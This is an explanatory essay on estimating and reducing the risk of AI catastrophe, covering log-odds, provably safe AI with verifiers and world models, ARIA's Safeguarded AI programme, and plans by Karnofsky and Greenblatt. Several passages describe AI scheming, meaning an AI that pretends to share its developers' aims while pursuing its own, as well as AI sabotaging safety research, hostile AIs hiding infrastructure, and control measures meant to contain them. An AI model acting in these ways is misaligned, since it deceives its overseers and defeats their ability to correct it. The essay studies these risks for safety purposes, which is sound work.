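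How much an improvement is worth depends on how likely success was to begin with. Yudkowsky explained why in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that builds trading drones with little thought for security. Amber, an investor, hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that advice might make success five times as likely, which would shorten the odds against it from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1. Both chances round to 0.0%. She says that if the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise 15% to 47%.

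If the odds of survival are o to 1, the probability of survival is o / (1 + o). A plot of this probability against the logarithm of the odds is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Doubling the odds adds about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of survival if they start at 1 to 1,000, and about 17 points if they start at 1 to 1. The last column of the table multiplies the odds of survival by 100, which is the same as dividing the odds of disaster by 100.

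| Odds of survival | Chance of survival | After doubling the odds | After multiplying the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| 1 to 49 | 2% | 3.9% | 67% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% | 92% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 99.999% |

When success requires many things to go right, improvements near the bottom of the curve tend to multiply in this way. Suppose survival depends on solving ten separate problems, and people have a 50% chance of solving each, so their overall chance is about 0.1%. Solving one of the problems for certain doubles that to about 0.2%, because failing to solve any of the other nine would still be fatal.

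How much an improvement in the odds helps depends on where humanity is on the curve, which the curve itself does not show. At a 90% risk of extinction, the bottom of MIRI's range, a hundredfold improvement in the odds of survival would give people about a 92% chance of surviving. Someone who puts the initial chance at one in a million would still expect to die, because the same improvement would raise it to only about one in 10,000.

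The curve also doesn't show how much work doubling the odds takes. Yudkowsky suggests in *AGI Ruin* that if developers could get the risk clearly below near certainty, slightly more effort would probably bring it under 5%. Going from a 99% risk to a 5% risk means improving the odds by a factor of about 1,900. He seems to expect that developers who understood enough to make an AI partly safe would soon be able to make it mostly safe.

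### Counting progress in log-odds

In 2022, Yudkowsky used the same curve to explain why people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed should keep working. In "Death With Dignity", he proposed judging work by how much it raises the log-odds of survival. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, whatever the starting point.

It takes about ten doublings to turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into an even chance. The first doubling adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 17. Someone who looked only at percentage points might dismiss the project behind the first doubling as worthless, although the tenth could not reach an even chance without it. Yudkowsky expected only a few such gains and did not expect them to be enough.

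Log-odds rise whenever the probability of survival rises, so both measures rank projects with known effects in the same order, but they differ in how large a gain appears. With 8 billion people at risk, doubling survival odds of 1 to 1,000 saves about 8 million lives in expectation, and doubling odds of 1 to 1 saves about 1.3 billion. The two gains are equal in log-odds. Log-odds are therefore useful for tracking progress from a bad starting point, but they are a poor measure of how many lives a project saves. Even a pessimist can justify working toward the smaller gain by the expected lives saved, without using log-odds.

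Yudkowsky also meant the proposal as a defence against wishful thinking. People who despair may assume a particular stroke of luck and pursue only plans that depend on it. He advised them to work on the situation as they actually see it, so that they could use whatever luck came. Christiano agrees that this is the more robust strategy. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim for the sake of argument but finds the talk of dignity depressing and demotivating.

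Christiano adds that much of humanity's chance of survival may come from the possibility that alignment is easier than feared, which would limit how much further work can help. Someone who gives a 90% chance that alignment is hopeless and a 10% chance that it is moderately hard, with even odds of success in the moderate case, has an overall estimate of survival of 5%. If safety work improves the odds a hundredfold in the moderate case and does nothing in the hopeless one, that estimate rises to 9.9%. If the 5% instead reflects many separate problems that the work can help solve, a hundredfold improvement in the overall odds raises it to 84%.

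## The view that safety can be proved

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers who succeed on the first try have strong theories that predict what will happen. Some researchers want to build AI systems around such theories and prove each system safe before anyone relies on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call this approach guaranteed safe AI. The paper's 17 authors include Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

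A guarantee in their sense can rule out failure or put an upper limit on its probability. They also accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate becomes accurate as a computer spends more time on it. Every such guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the world, so it is only as reliable as that model.

Advocates of provable safety want proofs because tests miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Theory can also improve safety, as it has for bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers understand them better. Engineers achieved this more than sixtyfold reduction without making collapse impossible.

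### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs depend on inputs, for example that a controller opens a valve when a sensor reads 140 degrees. It can't check whether opening the valve prevents an explosion, because that depends on the plant.

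The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier blocks every output it cannot prove safe. The approach therefore avoids Yampolskiy's demand that people be able to explain a system before they can control it. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a cautious verifier.

It also answers part of his objection that every verifier needs another verifier. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, and people need to trust only the short program that checks it. But no such program can confirm that the model matches the world or that the specification captures what people want. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting both right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

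Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives selected levels.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they are faithful simplifications of physical law | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
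| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 1: human judges' intuitions; 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests; 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures; 8: a search with a known limit on how much it has left unchecked; 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

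Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes today's usual testing. The parts need not all reach the top of their scales. Engineers might model a system's sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. A specification at level 7 would require someone to settle what humanity wants, but a few rules at level 3 can be enough for a chemical plant.

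### A worked example

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a neural network controls the cooling of a reactor. In the world model, the reaction heats the tank by 2 to 4 degrees a minute, and full cooling removes 6. The specification requires the temperature to stay below 150 degrees. The engineers add a rule that overrides the network and turns on full cooling whenever the temperature, read once a minute, is above 140.

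The proof has two steps. If the tank is at 140 degrees or below, the next reading can be at most 144, even with no cooling. If the tank is above 140, full cooling lowers the temperature by at least 2 degrees over the next minute. A tank that starts at or below 140 therefore never exceeds 144, however long the plant runs. The proof uses no facts about the network, so it holds whatever the network does, even if the network was trained to cause an explosion.

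Suppose the model also includes a chance that the cooling pump fails, of at most one in a billion per minute. If the engineers count every pump failure as a disaster, the proof now guarantees that the probability of harm over a year is at most 0.053%. If similar plants without the override overheat in 5% of years, the proof shows that the override reduces the risk by a factor of at least 95.

A guarantee of this kind quantifies safety, which reduces the disagreement between people who demand guarantees and people who count reductions in risk. Both would still have to decide whether a risk of 0.053% a year is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least", which also requires a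 number rather than zero risk.

The proof still has an advantage over testing because it covers every cooling setting the network could choose, as long as the plant behaves as the model assumes. Testers see only how the network behaves in the conditions they try.

Suppose the plant draws its cooling water from a river, and nobody included the river's temperature in the model. In a heatwave, full cooling removes only 3 degrees a minute while the reaction adds up to 4. The tank can then go from 144 degrees to 150 in six minutes with the cooling at full power. The proof is logically valid, but one of its premises is false that day, so neither the temperature limit nor the 0.053% applies.

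Engineers who had thought of the river could have entered cooling as a range from 3 to 6 degrees. The verifier would then have found no proof, and they would have known to install a larger cooler or slow the reaction. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such cautious ranges, along with monitors that compare the real system with the model while it runs and hand over control to a trustworthy backup if the two diverge. In the heatwave, a monitor could have detected that the tank was warming under full cooling and stopped the supply of chemicals.

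Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula that accounts for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten million per minute, this lower bound is about 95% over a year, or 99.99% over a day. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps only if the new check catches errors in the model, because a year of daily approvals otherwise carries the same risk of up to about 5%.

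Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is harder when the AI is capable. A hostile controller might wait for a heatwave that an ordinary one would meet only by chance. A more capable AI will be better at finding whatever the model leaves out, so a value of ε that is cautious for a simple controller could be far too low for a superintelligence.

### Whether the physical world can be modelled

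In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model the physical world well enough to get strong guarantees in the near term. He writes that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have no complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology.

Dickson's main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would lower a 50% risk of failure to 40%, a reduction by a factor of only 1.25. He adds that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash,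 despite heavy investment and the lives at stake.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee. If the verifier checks that the system is safe for every human behaviour in a broad range, the model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

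They also argue that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so such models must be possible. But the AI would need to predict only enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every way the AI could cause harm. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena and that engineering disciplines have formal models based on it. Another commenter objected that engineers mostly connect the levels with approximations that work only in particular cases, and rely on experiments where theory is inadequate. Even with a complete theory of particles, the engineers in the example would not have known how warm the river would get.

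Russell had made a point about choosing what to build, and Omohundro's better reply was to apply it to physical machines. An engineer who can't predict how a river will behave could instead cool a reactor from a closed tank at a controlled temperature. This works less well for anything that has to operate among people or other living things, which nobody can redesign.

Dickson's objection is most persuasive in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson answers that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compares the task to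 a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he was attacking something nobody had proposed, since the aim was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one narrower device, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make the pathogens on a list. But they also propose limiting the risk of any sequence in the same paper, and Dickson's criticism applies to that proposal. The narrower device is far more realistic, although it would not stop a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to list.

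Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. He expects that guarantees for physical systems would require continuous inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. They propose building up from simple, tamper-evident components, each with its own proof. Checking the machine is harder still for a chatbot used over the internet, because the user never sees the machine.

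### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even a perfect model would not settle what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if it causes a worse outcome than a chosen default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid cuts off one district to prevent a national blackout. The district is worse off than in the default, where it has power. If the only alternative was the blackout, the AI did no harm, because the district would have lost power anyway. If the AI could have cut off an idle factory instead, it did harm the district. Whether the AI did harm therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes and which default somebody chose.

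Developers can use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but a powerful AI may find ways to score well on the proxy while still causing the harm. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful avoids the need to predict the advice's consequences, but someone would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits. Young reports that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system check the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Engineers often solve large instances of such problems in practice, though.

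Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They add that specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

One commenter on Dickson's post described a limit that would remain even for pure software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet would have to cover every system the program might affect. Proofs are therefore better suited to protecting a well-understood system than to showing that a general-purpose AI is harmless.

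### Starting with bounded tasks

For these reasons Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that have simple specifications. Besides the DNA synthesiser, they suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop after a set time or have a remote off switch. They say these would be useful even if the more ambitious proposals fail. They also support using testing and other safety methods alongside proofs.

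Bounded tasks can reduce the danger from a superintelligence without proving it safe. Omohundro told the commenters that he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. One of them pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge" and said his designs for lasting safety required all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. Guaranteeing safety this way would depend as much on worldwide enforcement as on mathematics.

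The FAR.AI speaker also favours using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker thinks anyone who built only such tools, and no generally capable AI, couldn't compete.

### Progress by late 2026

The largest test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks what the AI does.

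The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce and check proofs. This partly answers Dickson, who expected major help from AI to come only with superintelligence, if at all. But Dickson had already granted that AI could help with proofs, and his doubts were mainly about models and specifications.

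ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects continue, including one on supply chains for medicines. That project's team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. A typical specification in her plan sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with the system doing nothing. The programme now aims to reduce risk by securing one system after another, which is closer to incremental safety work than the original plan was.

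The strongest evidence Ammann cites for verified security is about a decade old. In a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The effort needed to verify a system has historically grown steeply with its size, and ARIA is betting that AI can change that. Dalrymple proposed, as a demonstration, a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. That would be a valuable safeguard, but it is a long way from a proof about a superintelligence.

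In Tegmark's own, smaller example, his team extracted an algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The method turns an unreadable network into a program that people can verify, though so far for a task that is easy to specify.

Other researchers are looking for the missing theory. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants to do for AI safety what its founders and others did for cryptography. They turned vague ideas of security into exact definitions, then built systems that provably meet those definitions under stated assumptions. RESI also plans to identify which guarantees are impossible.

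In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal in July, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He founded it with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (Jackson), an interview in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The institute has $10 million in initial funding from the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving and is hiring dozens of theorists. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it will develop methods to quantify the risks of AI.

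Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. Tsimerman does not claim that a proof is close. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence".

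## The view that every reduction counts

Tsimerman's institute could be worth its cost even if it never proves a superintelligence safe. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians lower the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. He didn't need to know how worried he ought to be to make this calculation, and he joined the institute's scientific advisory panel without knowing.

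The figure is right only if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a cut from 10% to 9.9%. Lowering a 10% risk by a thousandth of its value, to 9.99%, would save about 800,000 lives. The expected number of lives saved is the number of people at risk multiplied by the drop in probability. The starting risk doesn't matter, so a cut from 10% to 9.9% is expected to save as many people as a cut from 0.1% to zero.

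By this reasoning, a guarantee that failure is impossible is worth only slightly more than a large reduction in risk. Lowering a 10% risk to 0.1% saves 792 million lives in expectation, and removing the last 0.1% saves another 8 million. Whatever the baseline, dividing the probability by 100 provides 99% of the benefit of removing the risk entirely. But 8 million expected deaths is still an enormous toll, so by the same reasoning people have a strong reason to keep reducing the risk.

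The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts people who have not been born yet. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he estimates that the loss from an existential catastrophe would be equivalent to more than 10^16 human lives, even if humanity never settles space. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is therefore worth at least 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. Bostrom's larger figure depends on how much weight future people deserve and on whether a reduction made today still protects them centuries later. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" that such estimates are inflated.

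Even if every reduction has value, some are not worth pursuing because the same effort could do more elsewhere. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself expects mathematics to help far less than an international treaty slowing AI development, especially in the short term. According to a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, the economist Robin Hanson once thought that perhaps a hundred people should study AI risk, and that most other effort would be wasted until the problem became clearer. But Hanson expected advanced AI to take centuries, which now looks much less likely.

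### Other threats and other safeguards

In the same set of interviews, Christiano gave a reason to doubt claims that any one thing greatly changes humanity's prospects. He said few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many did, almost none of that value would be left. Twenty independent threats of that size would leave 12% of it. He therefore started from a low estimate for any one threat, including AI, and asked whether the arguments were strong enough to raise it.

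They raised it to about 10%, which he thought a concerted effort could cut to 5%. His estimate stayed that low because he saw several ways to avoid disaster, any one of which would be enough. Alignment might turn out to be easy, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. Three independent ways, each with a 50% chance of working, would leave a risk of 12.5%, and a fourth would halve it.

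Yudkowsky thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas Christiano thought any one of several would be enough. In the earlier example with ten separate problems, solving one raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points. If there are three ways to survive and any one is enough, adding a fourth raises the chance by more than six points.

Readers of Shah's summary objected to the claim that few threats can be so large. One imagined several "death stars", each of which would destroy 90% of the future's remaining value. Three would reduce that value from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1. Removing one of the three would raise it only from 0.1 to 1, but if others had already removed two, removing the last would raise it from 10 to 100. The value of AI safety work therefore depends on whether other people prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics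 and nuclear war. If they fail, many of the people it saves will die anyway.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Coefficient Giving, described in 2023 how imperfect measures could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He called this "success without dignity", in reply to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity". Karnofsky gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He did not find this reassuring, but he argued that humanity's chances were high enough for extra effort to improve them noticeably.

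In his scenario, companies first build AIs with roughly human abilities and keep them safe by fairly ordinary means. They train some AIs to look for signs of danger in others. They search hard for situations in which a system misbehaves, then train the misbehaviour away. They may also find ways to train a system on its own internal states, for example to penalise dishonesty. Each measure has obvious flaws, but together they might work on systems that are not yet much smarter than people.

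The safe AIs then outnumber any dangerous ones and help to contain them. They could also make dangerous AIs rare in any one of three ways. They might find an alignment method that takes few resources and works on stronger systems, demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments impose strict standards, or find and fix security holes faster than attackers can exploit them.

Karnofsky compares such measures to a mosquito net with holes in it, which may still prevent malaria. He also notes that successful human projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, tend to look chaotic from close up. These comparisons show that flawed measures sometimes succeed, but a capable AI, unlike a mosquito, might deliberately look for the flaws.

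Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI might surpass human ability too quickly, even human-level AI might have dangerous ambitions, and a few hostile AIs might be able to do more damage than many friendly ones could prevent. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be right. That still leaves a lot of risk. If three independent objections each had a 40% chance of being right, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. He also took some comfort in how the leading models of the time were trained, which was mostly by imitating text, with little training that rewarded results. He expected training that rewarded results to become more common, and it has.

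His follow-up, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. Any of them could improve the odds without the others. The last is controversial because many people concerned about AI risk think another leading AI company does more harm than good.

People who believe that only a miracle can save humanity have little reason to do anything except buy time and look for brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks many more kinds of work are useful, including dull ones such as building good relations with regulators.

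### How much effort changes the risk

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts numbers on what effort could achieve. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. His plans run from strong to negligible political will:

- Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years developing AI slowly and investing heavily in safety.
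- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- Under Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months over its rivals.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort.

He estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Transformer quotes him as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

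Going from Plan E to Plan A divides the probability of takeover by about 11, so even a decade of close international cooperation falls well short of a hundredfold reduction. The remaining 7% is still a terrible risk. Greenblatt has guessed that an existential catastrophe caused by AI would kill a little under half of all people in expectation, so a 7% risk would mean roughly a quarter of a billion expected deaths.

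People who count reductions can lose sight of how bad the remaining risk is. One researcher described a plan that left a 10 to 20% chance of takeover, and later admitted to having forgotten how terrible that was. The researcher's own estimate had once been much higher, and constant arguments with more pessimistic people had made 20% feel low.

Although Plan A leaves the least risk, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D. The value of preparing for a situation depends on how likely it is and how much preparation would help. Suppose there is a 40% chance of ending up in Plan D, and some work would lower the risk there by 10 percentage points. That work would lower the overall risk by 4 points. If a situation has only a 5% chance of happening, work that lowers the risk there by 30 points would lower the overall risk by only 1.5 points.

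### Why Greenblatt does not expect high assurance

Greenblatt also argues that AI companies are unlikely to produce a high-assurance safety case for their most powerful systems. He defines this as a thorough argument that the risk is very low, for example that a company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of producing one if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

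Security is one obstacle, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. A company would have to protect its models from the most capable states, even when those states make stealing them a top priority. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this in four years, at least without badly slowing its own work.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Greenblatt considers a case where all the evidence turns out well, which he thinks is about 15% likely, and where it lowers his estimate of the probability of scheming to 3%. Lowering it further to 0.25% would require a company to have more evidence or safeguards strong enough to divide the odds by 13.

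Control measures might provide part of the needed reduction. They aim to stop an AI from doing serious damage even if it is scheming, for example by monitoring its work and limiting its access. Dividing the odds by 4 would leave a risk of about 0.8%, and dividing them by 10 would leave 0.3%, still slightly too high. Greenblatt thinks there is a 25% chance that even the fourfold reduction is out of reach for AI this capable, and a 40% chance that the tenfold reduction is.

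AI could speed up safety research before then. In Greenblatt's optimistic calculation, researchers gain the equivalent of six extra years, but five of those would come from AIs powerful enough to need safety cases of their own, since they might sabotage the research.

None of this means that disaster is likely. Greenblatt points out that an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to achieve than strong confidence in safety in 80% of cases. A company might build a harmless system and still be unable to rule out that it is scheming. A rule that required high assurance would stop that company as well as those building dangerous systems.

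Greenblatt therefore doubts that a relatively responsible company should pause on its own whenever it lacks such a safety case. A pause could last many years, and the company would lose the chance to use its own powerful AI to reduce the danger from others. He recognises that the leaders of less responsible companies will reason similarly. If every company considers itself the responsible one, they can all use this argument to justify continuing. He thinks coordination between companies could prevent this, but does not expect it soon.

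He also argues that a test designed for a safety case is of little use if the company would carry on after a bad result. He would prefer researchers to do work that could produce clear evidence of danger, which might persuade companies or governments to act, and work that shows which safety methods are most effective. His argument applies mainly to short timelines and weak regulation, because high assurance would be a more realistic aim with more time or with governments willing to enforce a pause.

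### Whether wanting certainty is a bias

If a hundredfold reduction in risk achieves 99% of what a guarantee would, people who refuse to accept anything short of a guarantee may be influenced by a common bias. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a certainty effect, in which people give a sure outcome more weight than its probability justifies.

People don't always prefer the sure outcome, though. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Most of that group preferred the gamble.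 Because the preference reversed when the wording changed, it is a poor basis for policy.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, measured how much people would pay to remove the last of a risk. They questioned more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, about a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet cleaner. Each product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The table shows how much more, on average, the shoppers said they would pay for each successive cut in both kinds of injury.

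| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

Standard economic theory predicts that people will pay a little less for each successive cut. They did offer less for the middle cut, but they offered four to eleven times as much for the last one, even though it prevented no more injuries. One explanation, from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, is that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are but treat zero as zero. If a 2% risk feels like 7% and a 1% risk feels like 5%, removing the last percentage point feels two and a half times as valuable as removing the one before it.

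The shoppers also disliked added risk. When Viscusi and colleagues asked about a version with one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, between 62% and 77% said they would not buy it at any discount. People who accept the familiar dangers of cars but reject a small new danger from AI may be reacting similarly. But the prices were hypothetical, and the researchers did not design the survey to measure how much the whole population would pay.

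Evidence from people who make or influence policy is weaker. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (1993), Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther sent a questionnaire to American legislators, judges, company executives, economists, environmentalists and waste experts, and 433 replied. In one question, landfills caused eight cases of cancer a year in a large city and four in a smaller one. Two options prevented six cases but left some in both cities. A third removed all the risk in the smaller city.

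In one version, the third option prevented six cases, like the other two, and 18% of respondents ranked it best. Ranking three equal options at random would put each first a third of the time, so this result is no sign of bias. In the other version, the third option prevented only five cases, which made it the worst, yet 42% did not rank it last and 11% ranked it best. Baron and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why American law required complete clean-ups. But most respondents ranked the third option last in that version, and some of the others may have been careless. In every group, fewer than half of the people contacted replied.

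People don't always favour eliminating what remains of a risk, either. In a survey reported in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life* (Horowitz and Carson, 1993), respondents preferred to reduce the risks that were higher to begin with.

Someone who would rather eliminate a 1% risk of extinction than cut a 10% risk to 5% can fairly be called biased, because the second choice saves five times as many lives in expectation. But not everyone who asks for a guarantee is making this mistake. Yampolskiy argues that even a tiny error rate will eventually cause a disaster, which is a claim about how risk accumulates. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for certainty. Their arguments could be wrong, but experiments on shoppers aren't evidence of that.

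### Zeckhauser's Russian roulette

A puzzle about Russian roulette shows more clearly how certainty can mislead. A player is forced to take part with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to have bullets removed. Most people would pay more to remove both bullets from a revolver that holds two than to remove one from a revolver that holds four. Richard Zeckhauser and Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational player would pay the same in both games. As the forum post *Zeckhauser’s roulette* explains, the argument assumes that the player has no heirs and that any money left over disappears at death.

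The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011) argues that removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun is worth the same price as removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, because each lowers the chance of death from a third to zero.

Suppose next that the player has a 50% chance of immediate execution and otherwise has to play with the three-chamber gun. Before he knows which will happen, he must decide how much to promise to pay to have the gun's bullet removed. The money is useless to him if the captors execute him, so the promise matters only if he gets to play, and he should offer the same price as before.

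In this last game, his chance of death is a half plus half of a third, or four in six. Paying lowers it to three in six. He faces the same chances when he pays to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun, so he should pay the same price for that too.

The argument can also be written algebraically. Let p be the chance of survival before paying and q the chance afterwards. Let u(w) be the value of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a value of zero. The most a player should pay is the x for which q × u(w − x) = p × u(w). Removing both bullets from a gun that holds two raises the chance of survival from 4/6 to 1, and removing one from a gun that holds four raises it from 2/6 to 3/6. The ratio p/q is 2/3 in both games, so x is the same.

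The formula also applies to a gun with a single bullet. Removing that bullet raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so the player should give up at most a sixth of the value of his life as it is now. To remove one of four bullets, he should give up to a third. Yet people tend to give up the most to remove the last bullet, although removing a bullet lowers the chance of death by one in six in both cases.

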